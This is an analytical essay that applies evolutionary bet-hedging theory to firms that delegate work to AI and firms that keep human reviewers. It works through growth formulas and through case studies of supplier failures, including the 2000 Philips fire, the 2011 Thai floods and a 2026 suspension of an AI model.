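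With the one-in-twenty yearly chance of failure, we can calculate the highest cost of caution at which hedged firms still grow faster than delegating firms in the long run. If a failure destroys a fraction $L$ of a delegating firm's business, and hedged firms are unharmed, the limits are

$$c_{\text{separate}} = -\ln(1-0.05L), \qquad c_{\text{together}} = -0.05\ln(1-L).$$

The first formula averages the loss across all delegating firms before taking the logarithm, because separate losses average out within each year. The second takes the logarithm of the whole loss and multiplies it by the loss's probability, because the entire group suffers it at once. Both measure the growth lost to caution as a difference in logarithmic growth, so the gap between 10 and 8 per cent growth is about 1.8 per cent instead of 2.

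| Business lost in a failure | Limit if firms fail separately | Limit if firms fail together |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.01% | 1.12% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| 90% | 4.6% | 11.5% |
| 99% | 5.1% | 23.0% |

When a failure destroys only a fifth of a firm's business, it hardly matters whether firms fail together. When it destroys 90 per cent, sharing the failure multiplies the highest cost at which selection still favours caution by two and a half. Under separate failures, this limit cannot exceed about 5.1 per cent, because on average no more than a twentieth of the firms fail each year. Under shared failures, it can rise without bound, because a practice that loses everything cannot recover through growth. Partly shared failures lie in between. If half of a delegating firm's 5 per cent risk comes from a common fault and half from its own mistakes, the limit for a 90 per cent loss is about 8 per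 cent.

Bet-hedging in the strict sense is needed only between the two limits. Below the lower limit, hedged firms have higher average results as well as steadier ones, so they outgrow delegating firms even if every failure is separate, and shared failures widen the gap. In the running example, where caution costs 1.8 per cent, hedged firms facing 90 per cent losses would outgrow delegating firms by about 2.8 per cent a year if failures were separate and by 9.7 per cent if they were shared.

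At that cost of caution, however, whether failures are shared changes which practice wins only if a failure destroys between about 31 and 36 per cent of a delegating firm. With smaller losses, delegation wins either way, and with larger ones hedging does. The case that shared failures make hedging win where it would otherwise lose is therefore strongest when caution is expensive and failures destroy nearly all of a delegating firm.

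A partial hedge can do better than using only the risky option or only the safe one. According to Heller and Nehama, the best policy uses some of the risky option whenever its arithmetic mean return exceeds the safe return. It uses the risky option exclusively only if that option's harmonic mean, which gives even more weight to bad results, is at least as high as the safe return. If shared failures destroy 90 per cent of delegated business, this rule favours a mixture when delegation raises growth factors in ordinary years by between 4.7 and 45 per cent.

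Suppose it raises them by 10 per cent. The best mixture is then to delegate about 57 per cent of the business. A firm that does this outgrows a fully hedged competitor by about 1.7 per cent a year, while a firm that delegates everything falls behind that competitor by 2 per cent a year. This assumes that the firm restores the mixture every year and that a failure in the delegated part does not harm the rest. The second assumption may well be wrong if the same customers depend on both parts.

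### The advantage of being rare

If a failure halves every other firm's business, the hedged firms' share of the market can at most double, however small it was. If the other firms lose 90 per cent of their business, hedged firms that started with 5 per cent of the market end up with about 34 per cent, nearly seven times their previous share, even if they gain no customers.

In Dempster's model, with the results of the two types uncorrelated, Frank shows that type 1 can expect to gain ground on type 2 when

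$$\mu_1 - q_1\sigma_1^2 > \mu_2 - q_2\sigma_2^2,$$

where $q_1$ and $q_2$ are their shares of the population. The penalty for variance grows with a type's own share, because a common type's good years also raise the market average and so bring it little relative advantage.

A rare type avoids most of this penalty, and so do delegating firms when they are rare. In the wet-and-dry example, Starrfelt and Kokko find that the dry-year specialist is expected to become more common whenever it makes up less than 44 per cent of a population shared with the wet-year specialist, even though it has the lower arithmetic and geometric means. The effect is especially strong here because one specialist's good years are the other's bad years.

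Suppose caution costs 8 per cent a year and a few delegating firms enter a hedged market. Relative to hedged firms, they multiply their business by 1.083 in nineteen years out of twenty, and by 0.108 when their shared system fails. On a plain average they gain 3.5 per cent a year, but their long-run growth is about 3.5 per cent a year lower than that of hedged firms. An observer would see delegating firms gain market share in nearly every year, even though, by this calculation, hedging should eventually win.

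The rare-type advantage matters most as a reply to the argument that herding leaves too few hedged firms for selection to act on. When losses are as severe as 90 per cent, a small minority of hedged firms can recover quickly. If the hedged firms that went from 5 to 34 per cent again grow by 8 per cent a year while the others grow by 10, their share slips to about 27 per cent after twenty years. A second failure of the same kind then raises it to 78 per cent.

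### What happens in experiments

In *Experimental evolution of bet hedging under manipulated environmental uncertainty in Neurospora crassa*, Graham, Smith and Simons (2014) tested the geometric-mean rule with a fungus whose spores can germinate or stay dormant. Dormancy wastes an opportunity in a good year but protects the spore in a bad one.

The experiment was based on a model that Cohen published in 1966. In its simplest form, a dormant spore survives any year without multiplying. A germinating spore leaves $Y$ offspring in a good year and none in a bad one. If bad years occur with probability $p$, long-run growth is highest when the dormant fraction is

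$$D^* = \frac{pY}{Y-1},$$

as long as this is no more than one. This is the same rule as Lo and Zhao's $p/c$ for human independence from AI, where $c$ is the fraction of good-year offspring that the cautious choice sacrifices. The dormant fraction should rise in proportion to the frequency of bad years. If selection instead favoured the highest arithmetic mean, dormancy should disappear altogether as long as fewer than half of the years were expected to be bad.

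Graham and colleagues let dormancy evolve under five regimes with different frequencies of unpredictable bad years. Their published data set covers 12 genetic lineages and 88 independently evolving samples. The final dormant fraction was proportional to the frequency of bad years, as bet-hedging theory predicted. It rose in samples that started with too little dormancy and fell in those that started with too much, so the result was not just a general shift towards caution.

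This is good evidence that selection can maintain a precaution against bad years even when it reduces growth in good ones, and that selection adjusts the amount of precaution to the risk. But the regimes differed in how often bad years came, and the experiment did not compare bad years that hit all lineages at once with equally frequent ones that hit lineages separately. It therefore supports the geometric-mean rule more directly than the claim that correlation strengthens selection. Each fungal lineage also hedged by keeping some of its spores dormant, which is closer to a firm that has people do part of its work than to a contest between fully hedged and fully delegating firms.

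Selection does not always produce a hedge when theory predicts one. *Adaptation to Temporally Fluctuating Environments by the Evolution of Maternal Effects* describes an experiment that exposed offspring to unpredictable oxygen shortages. The researchers expected mothers to evolve either broods with varied resistance or broods that coped adequately in all conditions, but they found little support for either. They measured variation in the glycogen that mothers supplied to their eggs, and acknowledged that an unmeasured hedge could have evolved. Still, a population can adopt a hedge only if the necessary variation arises, and a large potential benefit does not guarantee that it will.

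### When the geometric mean misleads

Frank warns that "the simple geometric mean slogan misleads as often as it helps". The rule gives the wrong answer if one applies it to individuals when selection acts on a whole type, or ignores how common the type is and where its members compete. Stearns adds that when bad results are very rare, risk-takers can outcompete cautious types for hundreds or even thousands of generations before the geometric mean becomes a good guide.

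Frank also applies this to economics, where the geometric mean is a good measure of success for an investor with a small fraction of the total wealth, but a corporation that controls a large fraction also affects the total it is compared with. When the returns of everyone who follows a financial strategy are correlated, the strategy's combined results are more variable and usually less successful in the long run. Frank found little economic theory that dealt with risk in terms of market share.

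It is especially easy to choose the wrong mean when failures are separate. In the earlier example, caution costs 8 per cent and a failure destroys 90 per cent of a delegating firm. If delegating firms fail separately, their combined business grows by about 3.5 per cent a year relative to hedged firms, so delegation spreads. Yet each delegating firm faces the same odds as it would under shared failures, and over a long period the typical one falls behind hedged firms by about 3.5 per cent a year. A shrinking number of lucky firms accounts for the group's growth.

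That cannot continue indefinitely with a fixed set of firms. As a few of them come to hold most of the delegated business, their separate failures stop averaging out, and the practice's long-run growth moves towards the geometric mean. New delegating firms could delay this by spreading the business more widely again, as each generation of plants spreads a genotype over many new individuals.

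## Who is hit: losses shared by delegating firms and losses shared by everyone

The bet-hedging argument requires only that delegating firms fail together. The argument that a shared failure erases the advantage of caution also requires that hedged firms lose as large a proportion of their business as delegating firms do.

### Correlation within a practice and between practices

Frank and Slatkin (1990), in *Evolution in a variable environment*, separated the variation of individuals from the correlations among them, both within a type and between types. Starrfelt and Kokko give the resulting formula for the expected change in how common a type is. With hedged firms ($h$) and delegating firms ($d$) as the two types, it is

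$$E(\Delta q_h) \approx q_h q_d\left[(\mu_h-\mu_d) + q_d\rho_d\sigma_d^2 - q_h\rho_h\sigma_h^2 + (q_h-q_d)\rho_{hd}\sigma_h\sigma_d\right].$$

As before, $q$ is a group's share of the market, $\mu$ is its average growth factor and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one firm's results. The correlation between two delegating firms is $\rho_d$, between two hedged firms $\rho_h$, and between a delegating firm and a hedged firm $\rho_{hd}$. The formula assumes that results vary modestly and that average growth factors are close to one.

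The difference $\mu_h-\mu_d$ is how much hedged firms gain or lose relative to delegating firms on a plain average. The term $q_d\rho_d\sigma_d^2$ is the penalty on delegating firms for failing together, which favours hedged firms. It is close to zero if there are many delegating firms and they fail separately. The term $q_h\rho_h\sigma_h^2$ is the same kind of penalty on hedged firms for their own shared losses.

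The last term depends on which group is larger. When hedged firms are a minority, $q_h-q_d$ is negative, so a positive correlation with delegating firms counts against them. A rare type that has its bad years at the same time as the common type loses some or all of the usual advantage of being rare.

The formula becomes simpler if both groups have the same variance $\sigma^2$ and the same internal correlation $\rho$. The bracket is then

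$$(\mu_h-\mu_d) + (q_d-q_h)(\rho-\rho_{hd})\sigma^2.$$

If a hedged firm and a delegating firm fail together as reliably as two delegating firms do, $\rho_{hd}$ equals $\rho$ and the second term is zero. This is the cancellation described earlier.

The wet-year and dry-year plants show how much the correlation between types can matter. With $\rho_{hd}$ at $-1$, the dry-year specialist is expected to spread whenever its share is below 44 per cent. With the same means and variances but zero correlation, that threshold falls to about 38 per cent. At a correlation of $+1$, the dry-year specialist is expected to lose ground however rare it is.

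### The condition for firms

The formula describes one period, and its approximation is poor for disasters. For the long run we can calculate the result exactly. Suppose a shared failure comes with probability $p$ each year and destroys a fraction $L_d$ of delegating firms' business and $L_h$ of hedged firms' business. Let $g$ be the logarithmic growth of delegating firms in a normal year, and let caution cost $c$ every year. The long-run growth rates are

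$$\text{delegating: } g+p\ln(1-L_d), \qquad \text{hedged: } g-c+p\ln(1-L_h).$$

Hedged firms therefore win in the long run if

$$p\,\ln\!\left(\frac{1-L_h}{1-L_d}\right) > c.$$

*The growth of relative wealth and the Kelly criterion* (Lo, Orr and Zhang, 2017) proves that when two investors each divide their wealth between two assets, the investor with the higher average logarithmic growth ends up with a share of their combined wealth that approaches one, whatever the two started with. The same result applies to groups of firms if we treat each group as one investor.

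The table gives the highest cost of caution at which hedging is still the better choice, assuming that $p$ is 5 per cent and that a failure destroys 90 per cent of delegating firms' business.

| Business hedged firms lose | What they keep, relative to delegating firms | Highest affordable cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 times as much | 11.5% |
| 50% | 5 times as much | 8.0% |
| 80% | twice as much | 3.5% |
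| 90% | the same | 0% |

If a failure destroys 90 per cent of delegating firms' business, hedged firms can lose 80 per cent of theirs and still gain from the failure, because they keep twice as large a fraction. In the running example, where caution costs 1.8 per cent, hedged firms come out ahead as long as they lose less than about 86 per cent. If the failure destroys only half of delegating firms' business, hedged firms can lose no more than 28 per cent. In a catastrophe, then, hedging stops being worthwhile only if both groups lose nearly the same share, but in a moderate failure it can stop being worthwhile even when hedged firms lose much less than delegating firms.

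When failures are rare, the market rewards caution only if hedged firms keep much more than the others. Rearranging the condition shows that the hedged firms' surviving fraction, divided by the other firms', has to exceed $e^{c/p}$. At a cost of 1.8 per cent, the ratio must exceed 1.44 for a failure that comes once in twenty years, 2.5 for one in fifty, and 6.3 for one in a hundred.

### Same size or same day

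The condition for firms does not contain $\rho_{hd}$, so long-run growth does not depend on whether hedged and delegating firms lose business at the same time. If hedged firms lost 90 per cent of their business as often and as collectively as delegating firms did, but in different years, they would still have no long-run advantage to offset the cost of caution.

It matters whether hedged firms' losses coincide with one another. Suppose each hedged firm has the same one-in-twenty yearly chance of losing 90 per cent as a delegating firm, but from causes of its own. With many hedged firms, these losses average out to 4.5 per cent a year, so hedging as a practice does better than delegating, and caution is affordable up to about 6.9 per cent instead of zero.

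Whether groups suffer losses at the same time affects how predictable the contest between them is. *When to Copy or Avoid an Opponent's Strategy* (Frank, 1990) models two rivals who divide their resources among several investments and compete for market share. The more alike their investments are, the less luck can change the gap between them. If the investments are identical, random changes in share disappear, and the rival with the higher average return wins with certainty.

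This also slightly qualifies Lo and colleagues' conclusion that two investors' shares settle at their starting values if both have the same average logarithmic growth. That holds if their results match in every period, as they do when a failure hits both groups equally. If their good and bad years differ but give the same average, chance keeps moving their shares, and one of them will often hold nearly everything.

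Firms can partly choose this correlation. In Frank's model, a contestant with the higher expected return should copy its rival exactly, because then bad luck can't overturn its advantage. A contestant with the lower expected return should be as different from its rival as possible, because it needs good luck to win. A delegating market leader would therefore benefit if hedged firms used the same cloud provider or payment system as it did. Hedged firms would benefit from using different ones, even if the leader's choice was slightly better on average.

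Lo and colleagues find a similar difference between large and small investors who try to maximise their expected share of total wealth. If one investor takes slightly more risk than the level that maximises long-run growth, a larger rival should also go slightly above that level, and a smaller rival slightly below it. By that logic, a hedged firm that grows large has a reason to take risks closer to those of its delegating competitors, at least if it cares mainly about its relative position over a limited time. The two models leave out customers, debts and closure, so they describe an incentive rather than what large firms do.

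### Equal losses in money

$L_h$ and $L_d$ are proportions of each group's business, so the same loss in money can give them very different values in the condition for firms. A loss of £10 million might mean a bad quarter for one firm but put another out of business.

The hedged firm's slower growth can make this worse. Suppose two firms each start with capital of 100, and their capital grows as fast as their business. The delegating firm grows at 10 per cent a year and the hedged firm at 8 per cent, so after twenty quiet years they have about 673 and 466 respectively. If a crisis then costs each of them 400, the delegating firm loses 59 per cent of its capital and the hedged firm loses 86 per cent. A loss of 470 would make the hedged firm insolvent but leave the delegating firm with about 200.

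Losses are most likely to be a fixed amount when the expense doesn't depend on a firm's size, as with rebuilding a basic computer system or paying for a compulsory audit. The effect may not matter if hedged firms lose less money because their reviewers kept the business running. But a firm that has spent its spare cash on reviewers may be poorly prepared for a month without income, even if those reviewers protect it well against wrong answers from an AI system.

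A few closures can change which practice wins. Suppose a failure takes half of delegating firms' business and a fifth of hedged firms' business. Hedging then wins if it costs less than about 2.4 per cent, so it wins at a cost of 1.8 per cent. Now suppose that every delegating firm survives, but a quarter of hedged business belongs to firms with too little capital to survive. Hedged firms as a group keep only 60 per cent of their business (three-quarters of 80 per cent). The limit falls to about 0.9 per cent, so delegation wins if hedging still costs 1.8 per cent.

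The reverse could also happen if delegating firms had borrowed heavily to grow quickly. Anyone who compares firms without accounting for their debts and cash reserves could mistake well-financed firms for careful ones.

### How a failure reaches hedged firms

A hedged firm can keep its own work going and still be unable to trade. Its reviewers may store their files with the same cloud provider as everyone else, or its customers may pay through a system that has stopped working. A second AI supplier doesn't help with either problem, and human reviewers help only if they can work offline and the firm can accept another form of payment.

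Zhang, Brennan and Lo (2014) argue in *Group Selection as Behavioral Adaptation to Systematic Risk* that individuals with highly correlated risks appear to be selected as a group, even if they act entirely independently. On that view, whether a firm is labeled "hedged" matters less than which other firms stop when it does. A firm with careful reviewers may belong with other careful firms when a model gives wrong answers, but with delegating firms when the cloud fails.

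Failures also spread from firms to their customers. In *Pirates without borders*, Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2023) studied the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, which they describe as the most damaging in history. The attack also hurt customers of the firms it hit directly, amplifying the initial drop in profits fourfold. Customers with fewer alternative suppliers lost more. In a draft of the same study, Crosignani and colleagues (2020) also found larger losses where suppliers made highly specific inputs, which are harder to replace.

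A firm can therefore lose a lot from a failure that never touched its own systems. But the fourfold figure is a total, and it could be large mainly because the affected firms had many customers. The condition for firms depends on the proportion that each group lost. The study also compares customers of the attacked firms with similar firms, not delegating firms with hedged ones. It supports the existence of indirect losses but doesn't show that they are large enough to erase the advantage of caution.

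Gofman (2020), who discussed *Pirates without Borders* at a financial stability conference, describes how losses can spread separately through sales, liquidity and computer systems. A stopped firm buys less from its suppliers and delivers less to its customers. It may also ask suppliers for more time to pay while giving its own customers less time. A hedged firm that sells to delegating firms could therefore run short of cash even while its own production works normally. Crosignani and colleagues found that cash reserves and bank credit lines helped affected firms through the shock, which suggests that holding cash protects a firm against a liquidity shortage in a way that human oversight does not.

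Falling demand can hurt hedged firms more than their rivals, because reviewers' wages don't fall automatically with sales. Suppose two firms each have sales of 100 and spend 60 on costs that rise and fall with sales. The delegating firm has fixed costs of 20, so it earns 20. The hedged firm has the same fixed costs and also pays 10 for reviewers, so it earns 10. If demand falls by a quarter, the delegating firm still earns 10, but the hedged firm earns nothing. The hedged firm could dismiss its reviewers, but then it would no longer be hedged.

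Rules that cover a whole industry can have the opposite effect on the contest between delegating and hedged firms. If a government responds to a failure by requiring human review everywhere, delegating firms have to hire reviewers, while hedged firms may already comply. Caution is then no longer a competitive disadvantage, although it spreads through law instead of selection. If the government bans the product, both groups lose the market. A flat licence fee or reporting duty falls between these cases and burdens small firms more, whether they delegate or hedge.

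### Losses that overlap and losses that add up

These indirect losses don't always weaken the case for hedging. Suppose an AI failure destroys 90 per cent of delegating firms' business, and the resulting slump halves what every firm has left. Delegating firms keep 5 per cent of their business and hedged firms keep 50 per cent, or ten times as much. That ratio is the same as it would be without the slump, so the highest affordable cost of caution is still 11.5 per cent.

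Now suppose the second problem is a payment outage that stops sales while delegating firms are already unable to supply. Delegating firms still keep 10 per cent of their business, because they can't lose the same sales twice. The outage leaves hedged firms with 50 per cent, only five times as much. The limit falls to 8 per cent.

Indirect damage reduces the advantage of hedging when it overlaps with losses that delegating firms have already suffered. A cloud failure that stops people and AI systems together is closer to this case. The advantage stays the same when indirect damage takes the same additional proportion from everyone, which is closer to what happens in a long recession after a short outage.

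The pessimistic view is thus right about some ordinary infrastructure. A company may pay for human oversight every year, then find that the failure it planned for also locks its employees out of their files. But a crisis in which everyone loses money doesn't by itself show that caution has stopped paying.

### When delegating firms use different suppliers

Variety among suppliers makes delegation safer as a practice because it reduces $\rho_d$. How much safer depends on how many suppliers have independent faults.

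The table shows the effect when each supplier has a 5 per cent chance of failing in any year and a failure destroys 90 per cent of its users' business. It assumes that hedged firms are unharmed and that delegated business spreads evenly across suppliers again at the start of every year.

| Number of AI suppliers | Highest affordable cost of caution |
|---|---|
| 1 | 11.5% |
| 2 | 6.3% |
| 4 | 5.2% |
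| 10 | 4.8% |
| Very many | 4.6% |

A second supplier removes about three-quarters of the extra selection that shared failure creates. The two suppliers both fail in the same year only once in four hundred years on average. The remaining 4.6 per cent is the limit for entirely separate failures.

Variety therefore changes the winner in this example only if caution costs between 4.6 and 11.5 per cent. In the running example, where it costs 1.8 per cent, hedging wins with any number of suppliers. The result also depends on business moving back towards an even split. If users of the failed supplier stay small, one supplier's users will eventually hold most of the delegated business, and the limit will drift back towards 11.5 per cent.

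Starrfelt and Kokko describe a similar effect in animals and plants that disperse their offspring. Spreading offspring across places with different conditions makes their results less correlated, so other forms of bet-hedging help less. In their rainfall example, the best mixed genotype produces 44 per cent dry-year plants when all plants have the same weather. If three-quarters of places are dry in a dry year and one-quarter are dry in a wet year, the correlation between two plants of the same specialist type falls from 1 to 0.25, and the best proportion of dry-year plants falls to about 30 per cent. If the share of dry places is the same every year, the best proportion is zero, because the wet-year specialist does better on average.

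Real organisms don't always follow this pattern. Starrfelt and Kokko mention a sea slug, *Alderia modesta*, in which mothers with widely dispersing offspring also vary the size of those offspring more than mothers whose offspring disperse less, although by the simple argument they should need that variation less. Perhaps the two hedges occur together because both have other benefits, or because dispersal leaves plenty of risk uncovered.

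This creates an awkward trade-off for regulators. Encouraging firms to use different AI suppliers would make a single fault less likely to stop most of an industry, which would help customers immediately. But the more this succeeded, the less market pressure firms would face to keep human oversight when it is expensive. A regulator that wanted both supplier variety and oversight would probably have to support oversight directly.

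The number of suppliers can also overstate how much they differ. If suppliers share a data centre, or their models make the same errors, adding more of them lowers the correlation less than the table implies.

### What to measure

One well-recorded failure could show how much more business hedged firms keep than delegating firms. Suppose hedged firms keep 80 per cent and delegating firms 50 per cent, a ratio of 1.6. Given the running cost of caution, such failures would then have to happen at least once in about 26 years for hedging to do better than delegating. We can't learn from a single event how often failures will happen, but people can compare this threshold with their own estimates.

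Any measure of how much business each group keeps should count firms that closed. A sample of survivors would miss the cautious firms that had too little capital to survive, and it would also make automation failures look milder for delegating firms. Sales on the day of the outage are not enough, because a delegating firm that loses a week's sales but keeps all its customers has suffered far less than one whose customers leave permanently. It would help to compare market shares shortly before the failure and perhaps a year afterwards.

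Before a failure, researchers would need to record which firms were hedged, because afterwards many firms will hire reviewers, and some will discover that the second supplier in their contract had never been connected. The comparison should also match firms by size, debt and cash reserves. Ideally it would include both hedged firms that used the same cloud and payment systems as delegating firms and hedged firms that did not. The difference between their losses would show how much of the loss came through shared infrastructure.

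Researchers could estimate the three correlations from smaller outages. For every pair of firms, they could record how often both lost business in the same week, then compare pairs of delegating firms, pairs of hedged firms and mixed pairs. A high correlation among delegating firms and a low one in mixed pairs would be some evidence for the bet-hedging view, provided hedged firms also lost less. The pessimists' view would be favoured if all three correlations were high and firms lost similar proportions of their business.

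Small outages may still be a poor guide to a large one. A hedged firm's reviewers might keep working through a two-hour cloud failure on what they already have, but have to stop during a two-week one. The most informative records would include how long each outage lasted and when hedged firms ran out of work they could do without the shared system.

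## What past supplier failures did to dependent and less dependent firms

Past supplier failures give a rough idea of how much more business a less dependent firm keeps and how long it stays ahead. The clearest records come from manufacturing, where companies publish their shipments. AI services also had several interruptions in 2026, but these were short, and their effects on customers are harder to measure.

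### One fire and two phone makers

In March 2000 a fire broke out at a Philips factory in Albuquerque, New Mexico, that made chips for mobile phones. The fire was minor, and staff put it out before the fire brigade arrived, according to a company history by Ericsson, the Swedish maker of phones and network equipment. It still disrupted the supply of chips. Ericsson and its Finnish rival Nokia together took 40 per cent of the plant's output, according to a business-school case study by Walker and Wilson, and both were about to launch phones that needed those chips.

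Nokia staff quickly passed news of the fire up to a team that already had a crisis plan. According to the blog Logistics Matters (2020), one group looked for other manufacturers, and two existing suppliers responded within five days. Walker and Wilson report that Nokia lost no phone production. At Ericsson, the technician who received the news did not tell his superiors until early April, and by the time the company reacted, it had few options left.

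According to the blog Logistics Matters, Nokia's profits rose 42 per cent in the third quarter of 2000, and its share of the world market reached 30 per cent. Six months later, Ericsson reported an annual loss of $1.68 billion in the division and a 3 per cent loss of market share, which could mean three percentage points or 3 per cent of its earlier share. A blog is a weak source for these figures, and the division's loss includes much more than the effects of the fire.

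Ericsson moved its phone business into a joint venture with Sony in 2001, while Nokia remained the largest phone maker for about another decade. The fire can explain only part of that difference. According to Ericsson's history, phones had become mass-market products, and people had assumed the technology was at fault whenever a phone failed to sell. This suggests problems that spare chips would not have solved. The chip industry also went into a slump. When Philips decided to close the Albuquerque plant in 2002, one of its executives called the downturn the worst the industry had ever experienced (Shepard, 2002, *Philips Semiconductors Closing Albuquerque Plant*).

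Nokia and Ericsson both depended on the plant. Nokia did better because it noticed the problem early and had other suppliers. Those suppliers may have helped partly because Ericsson was slow to respond. If both companies had asked for replacement chips in the same week, the remaining manufacturers might not have had enough for both. A backup supplier protects a firm best when few of its rivals plan to use the same one.

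### A factory on high ground

The floods that hit Thailand in October 2011 also gave one company a large lead over its main rival, this time through luck. The research firm IDC estimated on PresseBox that Thailand made about 40 per cent of the world's hard drives in the first half of that year. By the fourth quarter, the floods had directly disrupted at least 25 per cent of world production.

eWeek reported that Western Digital, then the largest hard drive maker, had 60 per cent of its capacity in Thailand. According to mrb's *1TB Hard Drive Prices up 180% in a Month*, all its Thai sites were in three industrial parks that flooded. Its rival Seagate also had a drive factory there, but on high ground. TWICE quoted an analyst at the research firm IHS who attributed Seagate's return to first place to "a fortuitous accident in geography".

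The table shows the two companies' shipments in millions of drives. The figures come from Evertiq's *Thailand Flooding helps Seagate move into first place* and from Tom's Hardware, including its *Western Digital Regains HDD Market Lead in Q2*.

| Quarter | Western Digital | Seagate |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2011 | 57.8 | 50.8 |
| October to December 2011 | 28.5 | 46.9 |
| January to March 2012 | 44 | 61 |
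| April to June 2012 | 71.0 | 65.9 |

The top five makers shipped 123.3 million drives in the last quarter of 2011, 30 per cent fewer than in the previous quarter, according to Semiconductor Digest (2012). Western Digital's share of these shipments fell from about 33 to 23 per cent. Seagate also shipped fewer drives, but its share rose from about 29 to 38 per cent.

Seagate's lead lasted two quarters. By the spring of 2012 Western Digital was ahead again, with 45 per cent of the market to Seagate's 42, and IHS expected it to stay ahead in the third quarter, almost a year after the floods. Part of this recovery came from buying the drive maker Hitachi GST earlier that year. TechPowerUp's *Western Digital Shakes off Thai Flood Impact* points out that Western Digital's 71.0 million drives include Hitachi GST's. Seagate had bought Samsung's drive business, which supplied 13 per cent of its shipments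 in the first quarter of 2012. These purchases complicate the comparison, but they weren't gains from the floods, because both companies had agreed to them beforehand.

The comparison depends heavily on the date chosen. In the quarter of the floods, Seagate kept 92 per cent of its earlier shipments and Western Digital kept 49 per cent, a ratio of about 1.9. One quarter later, excluding the Samsung drives, the ratio was about 1.4. In the running example, the ratio has to exceed 1.44 for caution to pay. A precaution that produced Seagate's result would therefore have paid on the first quarter's figures but narrowly failed to do so on the next quarter's.

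Over the two quarters, Western Digital shipped about 43 million fewer drives than it would have at its pre-flood rate, or 19 per cent of a year's output. It still made a profit of $483 million in the first quarter of 2012, and Seagate made $1.1 billion, after the price of a one-terabyte drive rose by as much as 180 per cent in a month. Supply Chain HQ (2012) reported in June that IHS expected prices to stay high even after shipments recovered, because mergers had left two suppliers with 85 per cent of the market.

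IDC expected the drive shortage to hurt makers of personal computers most and makers of servers and storage systems much less. Drives for large business systems were only 7 or 8 per cent of output and earned higher margins, so manufacturers restored that supply first. A buyer with no second supplier could therefore come through a shortage fairly well if it was a profitable customer.

Seagate had kept a factory in the same country as its rival, but the floodwater happened not to reach it. Market share shifted by nine or ten percentage points in a single quarter, yet the record shows no precaution by Seagate that would explain the shift. Other companies trying to learn from Seagate might therefore have copied something that hadn't protected it.

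### Famous cases and forgotten ones

People retell the story of the Philips fire because it ended so well for one company and so badly for the other. The accounts also draw on one another, so those that agree may be repeating the same reporting. An endnote to one account, published by Pearson, lists its sources as interviews, annual reports and numerous news reports, the best known of which is a *Wall Street Journal* article from January 2001. By then the outcome was clear, and it was easy to see Nokia's quick reaction as the cause.

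In August 2007, a power cut stopped six Samsung chip-making lines near Seoul. Fortune (2007) reported that share prices in the industry rose after an analyst predicted a delay of at least a month. Fortune later updated the article to report that production could be back by noon the next day. If it was, Samsung's rivals had almost no time to win customers. A list of famous failures leaves out little-known cases like this one, so it exaggerates how much a typical failure changes market shares.

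Studies of many firms are less vulnerable to this problem. Hendricks, Singhal and Zhang (2009) examined how share prices reacted to 307 supply disruptions that listed companies announced between 1987 and 1998. Share prices fell less at companies with more slack in their supply chains and more at companies that operated in more regions. Having several lines of business made no significant difference. Slack therefore seems to be a better hedge than diversification, although share prices reflect what investors expected at the time, not which firms later gained customers.

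Even this sample may miss companies whose precautions worked completely, because they had nothing to announce. Nokia did not mention the fire in its quarterly statements or its annual report for 2000, according to Logistics Matters. A study based on announcements would probably have included Ericsson's failure but missed Nokia's success, and so underestimated the value of preparation.

Barrot and Sauvagnat (2016) used natural disasters in the United States, so they did not need to rely on announcements. They compared companies whose suppliers had been in the path of a major disaster with companies whose suppliers had not. Sales growth fell by two to three percentage points at the companies with affected suppliers. As after the NotPetya cyberattack, the losses were larger when the supplier made specific inputs that were hard to replace.

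These average losses are much smaller than those in the famous cases. If a supplier's failure left a company permanently 3 per cent smaller, and such failures happened once every twenty years, it would be worth giving up only about 0.15 percentage points of annual growth to avoid them. That is less than a tenth of the growth that cautious firms give up in the running example. For hedging to be worthwhile, firms would have to give up much less growth for it, or the failures would have to be much worse.

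### Eighteen days without Claude Fable 5

The American AI company Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government ordered it to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to disable Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, for every customer to comply. It had roughly 90 minutes to do so, according to NDTV's *90 Minutes To Shutdown*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June and Fable 5 returned the next day, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026).

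The order did not affect Anthropic's other models. Requests to Fable 5 returned an error message directing users to Claude Opus 4.8, the company's previous flagship. Opus 4.8 was a worse model, but many customers had been using it the week before, so they had a substitute that they had never paid to maintain.

Mint's *Indian AI startups confront new risks after Anthropic pulls Fable 5* describes how several customers reacted. A medical AI group at Ashoka University had planned to test Fable 5 on its own benchmarks but went back to Opus 4.8. The founder of VetoAI, which makes software for lawyers, feared that American competitors would regain access before his company did. Astroyogi, an astrology company, already sent different tasks to different suppliers and switched between them. Another founder called it a blessing that the suspension came after only three days, because after a month people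 would have built their work around the model.

Usage data support that last point. Vercel, which routes requests from business software to many AI models, reports in *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) that Fable 5 had reached 22 requests for every 100 sent to Opus 4.8 in its first four days. That was fast growth, but few firms could have relied on the model enough by then to dismiss staff or drop another supplier.

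Customers lost access, and some had to change their plans, but evidence is lacking that those with alternatives gained at the expense of those without. Mint's report gives no sales or customer numbers for Astroyogi or its competitors. The suspension was also a mild test of delegating work to a model, because a firm could move to an older one without hiring anyone or signing a new contract.

### What the suspension did to Anthropic's own market share

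The data on AI suppliers are better than the data on their customers. On Vercel's service, Anthropic's share of spending fell from 65 per cent in May to 61 per cent in June, while OpenAI's rose from 13.3 to 16.1 per cent. OpenAI may have gained from the suspension, but Anthropic's June share was about the same as in April, and OpenAI's share of the text processed, measured in tokens, fell from 12.5 to 10.3 per cent.

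Ramp, a company that handles business payments, counts how many American businesses pay each supplier. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) puts Anthropic at 42.4 per cent of businesses in June, up 1.4 percentage points, and OpenAI almost unchanged at 39.5 per cent. Anthropic's share rose to 43.5 per cent in July (Ramp, *Cracks in the AI Thesis*) and 43.8 per cent in August (Ramp, *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*). Its share had been rising before the suspension, and VentureBeat (2026) reported that Anthropic first passed OpenAI on this measure in April.

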